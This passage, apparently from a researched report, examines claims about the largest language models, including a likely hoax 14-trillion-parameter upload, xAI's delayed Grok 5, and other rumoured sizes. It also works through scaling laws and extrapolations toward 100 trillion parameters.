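But large files don't show that anyone trained a model. Another user showed this with *vacuum-16t*, an upload of 16.5 trillion parameters that are all zero. Hugging Face calculates the parameter count from the labels at the start of each file and never reads the parameters themselves. Because every block of zeros is identical, the user had to send less than a megabyte of data for files with a nominal size of 8.25 trillion bytes. *leviathan-19t* then raised the record for empty models to 19 trillion parameters.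 According to the model card for *vacuum-16t*, its creator stopped short of 100 trillion because Hugging Face counts the full nominal size towards a user's storage limit. An empty model with 100 trillion parameters would use 50 trillion bytes of that limit.

Filling the numbat files with random numbers would have taken only slightly more effort, because a connection of one gigabit per second could upload them in about 17 hours.

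burner22's arguments for authenticity don't rule this out. One is that the numbers are consistent with the NVFP4 format, but random numbers would be too if a program had written them in that format. Another is that the files match the accompanying code, which only shows that the same person prepared both. The upload also includes a training log and test results, but these are text files that anyone could write.

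The codename is no better as evidence. burner22 says that "numbat" appears in source code that leaked in March 2026 from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Fortune (2026) reported that around 500,000 lines of code had leaked, but not the model's weights, and that Anthropic had confirmed the leak. Even if the codename is real, a hoaxer would have had about eight months to find it in the leaked code.

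burner22 claims that Anthropic's staff compressed the snapshot to test it on Amazon's Trainium2 chips. This detail counts slightly against the story, because Nvidia designed NVFP4 for its own chips, so it would be an odd, though not impossible, choice of format.

Much better tests exist, and some are easy. In a trained language model, words with related meanings have similar rows in the embedding table, so the rows for "Monday" and "Tuesday" should be far more alike than two random rows. Checking this requires only the embedding table and an ordinary computer. A hoaxer could pass this test by copying the table from an open model, so the next step would be to compare the weights with those of known models.

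The strongest test is to run the model on recent text and measure how well it predicts each word. A single machine can do this without enough chips to hold all 14 trillion parameters, by loading one layer at a time and passing a batch of text through it. Reading all the files once at 5 billion bytes per second takes about 26 minutes. A genuine model of this size that is 93% of the way through training, as burner22 claims, should predict text about as well as K3 or better, while random weights would do no better than chance.

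burner22's model card doesn't offer a result of this kind that others could check. It gives good evidence that the files could hold about 14 trillion parameters, but almost none that they contain a trained model, let alone one from Anthropic. A hoax seems more likely, and numbat shouldn't count towards the record unless somebody runs it and shows that it can predict text.

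## How have laboratories' announcements and rumours since 2023 turned out?

Developers have mostly been right about the sizes of models they were about to release and too optimistic about the dates. But they haven't released the biggest models they announced. Meta never released Llama 4 Behemoth, with about 2 trillion parameters, and xAI has yet to release the 6-trillion- and 10-trillion-parameter models that its founder, Elon Musk, listed in April 2026. Outsiders still can't check the rumours about OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but the usual rumoured size has fallen from 100 trillion parameters, for GPT-4, to about 10 trillion.

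A developer's claims about its own model deserve the most trust because it knows the model's size, though it may want to impress investors. News reports based on several insiders come next, followed by claims from rivals and outside commentators, and finally unsourced rumours.

### Fifteen months of waiting for Grok 5

Musk gives out parameter counts unusually freely, so xAI is a good test of how far to trust a developer's claims. (SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, and the business is now called SpaceXAI.) On 7 August 2025, Musk promised to release Grok 5, xAI's next flagship model, before the end of the year, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok 5 Leak Reveals an AI*.

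On 14 November 2025 Musk spoke at a conference held by Baron Capital, an investor in xAI. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he said Grok 5 was now due "in Q1 sometime" and called it "a 6 trillion parameter model". He said Grok 3 and Grok 4 had 3 trillion parameters, and that Grok 5 would be the largest model he knew of. The "leak" in IBTimes UK's headline seems to be mainly this public interview.

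Grok 5 did not come out in the first quarter of 2026. On 8 April Musk announced that Colossus 2, the company's data centre in Memphis, was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and another with 10 trillion. He didn't say which of the two would become Grok 5, as 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) points out. Geeky Gadgets' *Inside the Grok 5 Roadmap* nevertheless described Grok 5 as a model of up to 10 trillion parameters. This raised its reported size by two thirds, although Musk hadn't changed it.

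Geeky Gadgets reported that Musk also said pretraining the 10-trillion-parameter model could take just two months. If the run was under way in April, it should have finished by about early June. That month, as SpaceX sold shares to the public for the first time, Omni's *Glömda frågan vid hajpen*, a Swedish news summary, noted that no outsider knew when Grok 5 was coming. In August the company's managers told investors that Grok 5 might take in all of SpaceX's engineering data within the year, according to *SpaceX首次财报电话会议万字实录* (瓦砾村夫, 2026). A company still adding a large new body of training data probably isn't close to a release.

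On 10 November 2026, Musk predicted that Grok 5 "should exceed Opus 5.5", an Anthropic model, within "2 or 3 months", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). Grok 5 still wasn't out on 7 December, and SpaceXAI hadn't announced its final size or number of active parameters.

Each time Musk has given a date for Grok 5, it has been at most five months away. In the 15 months between his first forecast and his latest, the expected date moved back by about 13 months. The forecast size of 6 trillion parameters could still prove correct.

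### The Grok models that did ship

SpaceXAI released several smaller models in the meantime. Grok 4.3, which entered beta testing on 17 April 2026, had 0.5 trillion parameters, according to BestHub. Musk planned to follow it with Grok 4.4, with 1 trillion, in early May and Grok 4.5, with 1.5 trillion, three weeks later. Grok 4.4 seems never to have had its own public release. Grok 4.5 opened to the public on 8 July, according to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.6将于8月7日发布，几周后推出2.1万亿参数Grok 4.7* (2026), about six weeks later than Musk had planned.

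The next two models came out closer to their promised dates. On 28 July Musk promised Grok 4.6 for about 7 August and Grok 4.7, with 2.1 trillion parameters, a few weeks later (Mullick, 2026, *Elon Musk says Grok 4.6 is weeks away, Grok 4.7 to follow*). SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August. In early September Musk said Grok 4.7 would be out in ten days, around the 12th, according to The Standard, but it came out on the 21st.

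The last column of the table divides the actual wait by the wait that Musk promised.

| Model | Size Musk gave | Date of promise | Promised for | Result by 7 December 2026 | Actual wait ÷ promised wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 5 | None | 7 August 2025 | End of 2025 | Not released | Over 3.3 |
| Grok 5 | 6 trillion | 14 November 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Not released | Over 2.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | 1.5 trillion | April 2026 | Late May 2026 | Released 8 July | About 2 |
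| Grok 4.6 | 1.5 trillion | 28 July 2026 | About 7 August | Released 12 August | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 2.1 trillion | About 2 September 2026 | About 12 September | Released 21 September | 1.9 |
| Grok 5 | No new figure | 10 November 2026 | January or February 2027 | Open | – |

Every predicted date that has passed was too early. For the three models that shipped, the wait was between 1.5 and about 2 times as long as Musk had said. If his latest estimate is off by the same factor, Grok 5 will arrive between February and late May 2027. This range is rough because two of the three promised waits were only ten days long, and Grok 5 has already overrun by more than any of the three models did.

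The sizes have proved more accurate than the dates, although SpaceXAI's announcements don't give parameter counts. Reports of Grok 4.6's size conflict, perhaps because Musk gave it together with that of Grok 4.7. Grok 4.6 almost certainly has 1.5 trillion parameters. Qazinform's *Musk sets August target for Grok 4.6 launch* attributes that figure to a post by Musk and gives 2.1 trillion for Grok 4.7. After Grok 4.6's release, iProfesional's *Elon Musk anticipa que Grok 4.7 llegará en 10 días* repeated both numbers.

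The developer's descriptions also fit this. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) says that Grok 4.6 builds on Grok 4.5 and had a longer run of supplemental training, which suggests that the two share a base model of 1.5 trillion parameters. *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes a "new, larger base model", so the increase came with Grok 4.7.

Grok 4.7 was 40% larger than Grok 4.6, and Musk had expected it to be slightly slower, but SpaceXAI launched it at the same speed and price. An estimate of its size based on speed and price would therefore have missed the increase.

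If Musk was right that Grok 3 had 3 trillion parameters, it is larger than all these models and also larger than Grok 4.8, which he put at 2.5 trillion in September. That would make the largest Grok the public has been able to use nearly two years old.

This makes it easy to draw a misleading trend. From Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.7, the size rose from 0.5 to 2.1 trillion parameters in five months, doubling every two and a half months, the same pace that misled Jensen Huang in 2021. At that pace, Grok would reach 100 trillion parameters by the end of 2027. But a trend line starting at Grok 4, which had 3 trillion parameters in July 2025, would show the models shrinking.

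### Why is the bigger model late?

Musk mostly attributes the delays to the stages after pretraining, when developers teach the model to follow instructions and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's better attempts at tasks. Grok 4.7 may have been late because its reinforcement learning penalised long answers too heavily, which made it give up early on difficult tasks and check its work badly, according to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026).

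Grok 4.8 shows how long the work after pretraining can take. On 14 September Musk said that the model would finish training that week and begin reinforcement learning. On 10 November he described it as "not yet incredible". On 7 December, nearly three months after pretraining was due to end, several versions were still in beta testing, even though the model has only a fortieth of 100 trillion parameters. A laboratory could finish pretraining a hundred-trillion-parameter model months before the public heard of it, so a forecast of when one will be trained should be earlier than a forecast of its release.

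The company also rewrote the software it uses to train and run its models, which took six to eight months, according to 新智元. IBTimes UK reported that engineers from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, contributed to the work. Musk expects the rewrite to benefit future models, but it could easily have delayed the largest training runs.

A shortage of chips looks like a less likely cause. Colossus 2 also supplies Anthropic with computing power, under an agreement covering about 325,000 Nvidia chips, according to a SpaceX filing that 新智元 describes. The company signed a further $6.7 billion of cloud contracts in the first weeks of the third quarter, 瓦砾村夫 reported. It would be strange to rent out so much capacity, some of it to a direct competitor, if more chips were all that Grok 5 needed. (SpaceX may simply have wanted the money, of course.)

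Another possibility is that training a model of 6 or 10 trillion parameters isn't yet worthwhile. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, and Grok 4.6 scored 61, apparently with no more parameters. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which is probably much larger, scored 62.

Other companies are also looking for ways to improve models without making them larger. GLM-5.4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, has 750 billion parameters but runs the same layers several times on each input, and it supposedly performs like a model with 2 to 3 trillion, according to 新智元. Even in the interview where he announced 6 trillion parameters, Musk said that "intelligence per gigabyte" was important to measure. If developers can keep improving small models this cheaply, the very large models they announce will often arrive late or not at all.

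### Behemoth, the giant that Meta didn't release

Meta never released Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest language model it has announced. The company presented it in April 2025 as a mixture of experts with nearly 2 trillion total parameters, 288 billion of them active. Meta released the two smaller Llama 4 models and said that Behemoth was still training. In May, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta was delaying it.

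There is little reason to doubt Behemoth's stated size. Meta had used the model to help train a smaller one and had published Behemoth's test scores, so a large, working model evidently existed. A forecast that Meta would train a model with about 2 trillion parameters could reasonably count as correct, but a forecast that Meta would release one would have to count as wrong.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is the clearest success among these announcements and rumours. The company published the weights as promised, so anyone can check the model's size.

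### ByteDance's 10-trillion-parameter run

In August 2026 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, was training a model with as many as 10 trillion parameters. Free Press Journal's *ByteDance Is Reportedly Training A 10 Trillion-Parameter AI Model* says that the newspaper couldn't verify the details itself and that ByteDance had not immediately responded to its request for comment.

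This is decent evidence that ByteDance had a very large run under way, but weaker evidence for its size, because "as many as" makes 10 trillion a maximum and the final count was not yet fixed. The model would have more than three times as many parameters as Kimi K3 at 10 trillion, but less than twice as many at 5 trillion, the size that several other Chinese labs were said to be working on.

ByteDance's run isn't late yet. Pretraining typically takes three to six months, according to the story, and fine-tuning follows. If ByteDance started shortly before the story appeared, pretraining would end between November 2026 and February 2027. The story makes Huawei's forecast of Chinese models with 10 to 40 trillion parameters by 2028 more plausible, at least at the low end.

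### Where did the 10 trillion for Mythos and GPT-6 come from?

Anthropic has never published the size of Claude Mythos, the model it announced in April 2026 and at first offered only to selected partners. A figure of 10 trillion parameters appeared almost at once. The Indian Express's *Too powerful to release* quoted the commentator Nina Schick, who wrote that Mythos had "Ten trillion parameters: the first model in this weight class" and put its training cost at ten billion dollars. The quotation gives no source for either number, and she may have got the parameter count from somebody else.

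The claim to be first is wrong on a simple count of parameters, because Alibaba's M6-10T had 10 trillion in 2021. The cost is also hard to square with the size. 钛媒体's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, an August 2026 article on a Chinese business site, works through an example with 10 trillion total parameters, 1 trillion active ones and 15 trillion tokens of text:

6 × 1 trillion × 15 trillion = 9 × 10^25 FLOP

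Under the article's assumptions, 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips could do this in about a month, for $100 million to $200 million in rent. Schick's figure is at least 50 times higher. A dense model trained on the same text would need ten times as much computation, which would still cost only $1 billion to $2 billion. Her $10 billion could include salaries, failed experiments and buildings, or Anthropic might have used far more text. But the two numbers are round and have no source, so they are more likely to be guesses.

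By August the rumoured figure was slightly lower. The Financial Times cited industry estimates of about 8 trillion parameters for Mythos 5 and 5 trillion for Fable 5. These estimates may be better informed, or they may be the same rumours after further repetition. Mythos 5 might also be a different size from the April model. Li's estimate for Fable 5 has such a wide range that it is consistent with 5 trillion and many other sizes.

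The rumour about OpenAI's GPT-6 is weaker still. The 钛媒体 article opens with an unattributed rumour that the forthcoming model has 10 trillion parameters. Later in the same article, the writer treats the number as OpenAI's own claim, made to show that it leads the field. A similar change took more than a year and several retellings for the GPT-4 rumour, which began as a chip maker's remark and came to be reported as a fact about OpenAI.

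The article also attributes Mythos 5 to OpenAI in one place and to Anthropic's Claude family in another. It describes Astra as a separate OpenAI model with fewer than 10 trillion parameters. The following month, OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. If the article was right about Astra, the rumour about GPT-6 was wrong, at least for the publicly available version. OpenAI doesn't appear to have confirmed or denied either figure.

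| Model | Claim | Source | Strength of source | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Behemoth | About 2 trillion, April 2025 | Meta | Developer | Never released |
| Claude Mythos | 10 trillion, April 2026 | Schick | Commentator with no stated source | Model exists, size unpublished |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion, July 2026 | Moonshot AI | Developer | Weights published, size confirmed |
| ByteDance's model | Up to 10 trillion, August 2026 | Financial Times | Press, with several unnamed insiders | No known release |
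| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 8 and 5 trillion, August 2026 | Financial Times | Press, repeating industry estimates | Models exist, sizes unpublished |
| GPT-6 | 10 trillion, August 2026 | 钛媒体 | Rumour with no source | GPT-6 Astra released, size unpublished |

The figure of 10 trillion parameters is suspicious because the same round number is given for Musk's largest run, ByteDance's model, Mythos and GPT-6. Labs may well be aiming for that size, since it is a natural next step from 2 or 3 trillion. But people who hear about one such model could also assume that every leading lab must have one. Only two of the four claims, Musk's statement and the Financial Times report, have an identifiable basis, and both describe unfinished runs.

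### Has anyone claimed 100 trillion since 2025?

No AI company seems to have claimed in 2025 or 2026 that it had trained or was training a language model with 100 trillion parameters. Numbers of that size appear in the title of Chen and colleagues' paper on recommender systems, Manifold's market on GPT-5 and one of Li's early estimates for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none of these was a developer's claim about its own language model.

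Even the largest recent claims about language models are far below a hundred trillion parameters. The numbat upload, probably a hoax, supposedly has about 14 trillion, and the highest figure a developer has given for a model it was training is 10 trillion, from Musk.

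## How fast has model size grown, and why did the early trend break?

The largest language models grew about 1,500-fold between 2018 and 2020. At that pace, somebody would have trained one with 100 trillion parameters around January 2022. Growth slowed first because it had become too expensive, and then because researchers found that the models already had too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on. Total parameter counts have been rising again since 2025, but extrapolating from two models gives dates from 2030 to 2060 for reaching 100 trillion, depending on which two are chosen.

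### A line that reached 100 trillion in 2022

OpenAI's first GPT had 117 million parameters in June 2018. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in February 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in May 2020. Extending the line from GPT-2 through GPT-3 takes three steps:

1. Going from 1.5 billion to 175 billion is a 117-fold rise, or 6.9 doublings. It took 15 months, so the size doubled every 2.2 months.
2. Going from 175 billion to 100 trillion is a 571-fold rise, or 9.2 doublings.
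3. At 2.2 months each, those take 20 months, which leads from May 2020 to January 2022.

The trend looked solid because the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 had the same doubling time, but all three models came from one company that was quickly raising its spending from a low level. Nobody can keep up their pace of 45-fold growth a year for long, because a dense model 45 times larger needs 45 times as much computation even if the amount of text stays the same. By January 2022 the largest dense language model, Megatron-Turing NLG from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters, and the trend line was too high by a factor of almost 190.

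The market research firm Omdia estimates that frontier models grew more than 100-fold between 2019 and 2021 but have grown only about 5% a year since (BizTechReports, *Frontier AI model growth slows as small models scale up*, 2026). Omdia analyst Alexander Harrowell points out that earlier slowdowns came during "AI winters", when the whole field was struggling. This one came during a boom, so it needs a different explanation.

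### Bigger models or more text?

In 2020, developers had a scientific reason to prefer larger models. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measured how a model's loss, or how badly it predicts text, changes with its size, the amount of training text and the computation used in training. The loss followed a power law, meaning that each doubling of size or text cut the loss by about the same small percentage. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

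Larger models also learned more from each token, so Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best use of a fixed amount of computation was to train a very large model on fairly little text and stop long before it had learned all it could. In the version given by *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the best number of parameters grows as computation to the power of 0.73, and the best number of tokens as computation to the power of 0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times as much computation should use 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text.

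*A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) notes that most large dense models before 2022 were trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size.

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different conclusion after training more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They analysed the results in three ways. One was to train models of a fixed size for different lengths of time, and another was to fix the computation and vary the size. They also fitted this formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters and D training tokens, as *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the work, sets out:

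L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the loss from having too little text. Making a model larger shrinks only the parameter term, so eventually almost all the avoidable loss comes from the shortage of text. All three analyses implied that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, each roughly as the square root of the computation. The best ratio was around 20 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 used 1.7.

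Suppose a developer has 100 times the computation that went into GPT-3. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so GPT-3 needed 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, and the developer has 3.15 × 10^25. Under the 2020 rule, the developer multiplies GPT-3's parameters by 100^0.73, or 29, and its tokens by 100^0.27, or 3.5. Under the 2022 rule, the developer uses 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with N parameters takes 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², FLOP to train, and N is about 510 billion.

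| | 2020 rule, starting from GPT-3 | 2022 rule, 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 3.15 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.15 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Parameters | 5 trillion | 510 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 10 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 0.2 | 20 |

For the same amount of computation, the best model under the 2022 rule is a tenth the size of the best model under the 2020 rule, and the gap widens as computation increases. A dense model with 100 trillion parameters becomes the best choice at about 6,000 times GPT-3's computation under the 2020 rule, but at about 4 million times under the 2022 rule.

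Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule directly, which is much stronger evidence than a fitted curve. Their company, DeepMind, had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. They used the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3 and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on a large range of tasks. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it averaged 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher.

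The exact ratio is less certain than the direction. Later work cited in *Chinchilla Scaling* found that the best number of tokens per parameter is lower for higher-quality text. At 5 tokens per parameter, the model in the example would have 1 trillion parameters, twice as many but still a fifth of what the 2020 rule gives. The largest of the 400 models was more than 6,000 times smaller than a hundred-trillion-parameter model, so applying the rule at that size is a very long extrapolation.

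Cost had already stopped the growth in model size by March 2022, when the Chinchilla paper, which people often credit with ending it, came out. Dense models had by then fallen almost 190-fold behind the trend. Chinchilla removed the main reason for resuming the growth, since a lab with more money now had something better to spend it on than size.

### Why did the models get smaller?

GPT-4 was probably about ten times larger than GPT-3, but by Erdil's count that increase took two years and nine months. Extending this slower trend from March 2023 gives 100 trillion parameters in about December 2027, which agrees with TIME's forecast that year of "less than five years". It also gives about 8 trillion for the end of 2024, but Erdil estimated that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the models released that year, had only around 200 billion and 400 billion.

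Chinchilla's rule can't explain this by itself, because it counts only the computation used in training. A company trains a model once but runs it for every token that users read or write. Serving a token takes a third of the computation of training on one, so serving has used as much computation as training once users have read or written three times as many tokens as the training text contained. For the 510-billion-parameter model in the example, that is 30 trillion tokens. A service with 100 million users who each read or write 10,000 tokens a day would reach that total in a month.

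With that many users, a developer saves money overall by making the model smaller than the 2022 rule suggests and training it on even more text. Training costs more for the same quality, but running the model afterwards costs less per token.

Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus, its largest model, $15 for the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $4 for the small Claude 3.5 Haiku, according to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*. Sonnet was newer than Opus and cost a fifth as much, and Anthropic said it outperformed Opus on a number of tests. If so, few customers would pay for the larger model.

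Small models improved quickly between 2022 and 2024. Scientific American reported that the smallest model scoring above 60% on MMLU had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion by 2024, a 142-fold reduction. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* lists some of Epoch AI's explanations, including better use of synthetic data, which is training text written by other models. Models had also begun to use more computation to reason before answering, and a small model needs much less of it to produce a long answer.

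Accounts differ on whether the large models had also started to disappoint. Anthropic had promised Claude 3.5 Opus for late 2024 but never released it. Bloomberg reported that the model's release had slipped, and that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were disappointed with recent large training runs. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic had finished the model, that it worked well, and that the company used it to generate training data for Sonnet and evaluate Sonnet's answers.

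Either way, Anthropic sold the smaller model. If SemiAnalysis was right, a lab may never sell the largest model it has trained, and a record of released models will understate how large models have become.

### How mixtures of experts brought growth back

In December 2024, Epoch AI expected the next generation of models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, to return to GPT-4's size or slightly exceed it. Developers returned to that size by adding parameters that are inactive for most tokens.

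In January 2021 Google researchers presented the Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.571 trillion parameters, usually rounded to 1.6 trillion. It had 2,048 experts in a layer, and the router sent each token to just one of them, while earlier designs had used at least two. This let the researchers add parameters with almost no extra computation, which is how they reached nine times GPT-3's size within eight months of its release.

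Memory was the obstacle to selling such a model, because all the experts have to be in memory at once. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.1 trillion bytes of memory, too little for Kimi K3, whose parameters take up about 1.6 trillion bytes even at 4.5 bits each. Nvidia's newer racks connect 72 chips closely enough to work almost as one machine, and have roughly 13 trillion bytes in total. Once all the experts fit and enough users share them, adding more experts raises the cost of each token only a little. Models with several trillion parameters therefore became practical as companies installed these racks.

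But active parameters have grown too. Kimi K2, from July 2025, used 32 billion of its 1 trillion parameters for each token, and K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion. Moonshot AI nearly tripled the model's size but kept the share of active parameters almost the same, so the computation needed for each token also grew.

### When would the present growth reach 100 trillion?

The date when a model reaches 100 trillion parameters depends on the size of the latest model and how long each doubling takes. For example, going from K3's 2.8 trillion parameters to 100 trillion is a 36-fold rise, or 5.2 doublings. Moonshot AI's models grew 2.8-fold in the twelve months from K2 to K3, or one doubling every 8.1 months. At that rate, 5.2 doublings would take 42 months, counting from July 2026 to January 2030.

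| Line drawn through | Growth | Time per doubling | Remaining rise | Reaches 100 trillion | Basis for the sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch Transformer (1.571 trillion, January 2021) and Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion, July 2026) | 1.8-fold in 66 months | 79 months | 36-fold | Mid-2060 | Both published |
| Kimi K2 (1 trillion, July 2025) and Kimi K3 | 2.8-fold in 12 months | 8.1 months | 36-fold | Early 2030 | Both published |
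| GPT-4 (1.8 trillion, March 2023) and Claude Mythos (10 trillion, April 2026) | 5.6-fold in 37 months | 15 months | 10-fold | Mid-2030 | A leak and a rumour |

The two lines that end at Kimi K3 give dates thirty years apart only because they start at different points. Their numbers are equally solid, and both lines describe open-weight models, now that Google has released the Switch Transformer's weights as well.

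The trend line from the Switch Transformer probably gives too late a date. Google built that model for research, when adding parameters in experts took little extra compute and nobody had to serve them to millions of users. Comparing it with a finished product hides the period in between, when the largest models shrank and then grew again. Omdia's growth rate of 5% a year has the same weakness. Applied to K3, it would give a date of about 2100 for 100 trillion parameters.

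The line from K2 to K3 has the opposite problem, because it measures a single jump. Moonshot AI kept the size at about 1 trillion parameters in K2.5 and K2.6. Just before K3 came out, the largest recent open model was DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion. A line drawn then would have shown 1.6-fold growth in a year and reached 100 trillion in 2035, five years later than the line from K2 to K3.

The 2030 date looks a little less accidental when the trend is measured from an earlier model. Meta released the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and model size grew 6.9-fold in the two years from then to K3. Extending that growth rate again gives early 2030. But Llama 3.1 is dense, so part of the growth came from the switch to mixtures of experts, which a developer can make only once.

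Extending the line from GPT-4 to Mythos gives a date that agrees with the 2030 forecasts, but this is weak support. GPT-4's 1.8 trillion parameters come from a well-supported leak, but the 10 trillion for Mythos comes from a commentator who gave no source, and the date depends heavily on it. If the line instead runs through 8 trillion in August 2026, the size the Financial Times later cited for Mythos 5, it reaches 100 trillion in mid-2032. If the largest model in August 2026 had only 5 trillion, the size given for Fable 5, the date would be 2036. With Li's estimate of 3.5 trillion for Fable 5, it would be 2043.

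All these dates also depend on growth continuing at a steady rate through another 10- to 36-fold increase. The 2018 to 2020 trend failed within two years, even though its three points fell almost perfectly on a line, a better fit than any trend available now.

### Does progress still come from size?

Labs will keep building larger models only if greater size remains worthwhile. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released in November 2026, provides unusually good data on this. It gives the loss of OpenAI's models after pretraining, measured on part of the company's own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a more recent model, which began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, the average uncertainty in GPT-4's predictions was equivalent to a choice between 2.5 equally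 likely tokens, and in the recent model's to a choice between 2.1.

The loss barely changed between GPT-4 and the end of 2025. GPT-4o had a loss of about 0.904 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had 0.902, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. If GPT-4o really had only around 200 billion parameters, against GPT-4's 1.8 trillion, OpenAI made up for the smaller size with better data and methods.

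GPT-4.5 is the exception, and it suggests that size still helps. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* attributes its lower loss of 0.876 to its larger size. Yet it scored only 137 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, while o3 scored 149 with a worse loss. Reinforcement learning had improved o3 in ways that pretraining loss doesn't measure. A lab choosing between reinforcement learning and a bigger model in 2025 would have had little reason to build the bigger model.

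Then the loss began to fall faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's 13 data points for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. The factor could be from four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

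These losses are not a reliable guide to model size, because GPT-4o shows how much of an improvement can come from other sources. If size accounted for the whole drop from 0.91 to 0.76, and each doubling of size cut the loss by 5%, the drop would take 3.5 doublings. The recent model would then be about 11 times as large as GPT-4, or 20 trillion parameters. If each doubling cut the loss by only 3%, the model would have about 109 trillion.

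OpenAI gives no model sizes and attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computation, and to a lesser extent to AI doing some of the work. Some of that computation may well have gone into larger models. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong user suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem in early 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing capacity in quick succession. If so, size contributed to the jump, but a lab can catch up like this only once, so a forecast shouldn't extend the new slope for years.

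The data may also be misleading. OpenAI split text into longer tokens for GPT-4o than for GPT-4. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so unless OpenAI corrected for this, GPT-4o looks worse than it should. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the whole curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, which thezvi doubts but considers possible. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. This makes it less likely that the shape is purely an artefact.

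Anthropic's figures come from the two people who led the 2020 research in favour of large models, one of whom, Jared Kaplan, is now the company's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but stresses that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same loss, while their scores on the capability index rose from 130 to 140.

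Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in December 2026 that most of the year's Claude models had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some much less, and that a lot of the recent progress came from better algorithms. He also thinks outsiders generally overestimate how much computation Anthropic uses, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

With 10^26 FLOP, a dense model of 100 trillion parameters could train on only 167 billion tokens, about half as many as GPT-3 did, so none of the models under that limit can be a well-trained dense model of that size. A mixture of experts with 100 trillion total parameters could train on 15 trillion tokens and stay under the limit if it used only about 1 trillion parameters for each token.

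## What would it take to train and run such a model?

Training a model with 100 trillion parameters could take more computation than any company is likely to have by 2030, or only two or three times as much as the largest known training run. The amount depends on how many parameters the model uses for each token and how much text it is trained on. A mixture of experts would also need manageable amounts of memory and text. The bigger problems are that 2026 chips would run such a model slowly, and that it may not be much better than a model a tenth of its size.

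### A thousandfold difference in computation

One formula gives the computation for both dense models and mixtures of experts:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a dense model with 100 trillion parameters needs 2,000 trillion (2 quadrillion) tokens:

6 × 100 trillion × 2,000 trillion = 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP

A mixture of experts with the same total might have 2 trillion active parameters and train on 100 trillion tokens:

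6 × 2 trillion × 100 trillion = 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP

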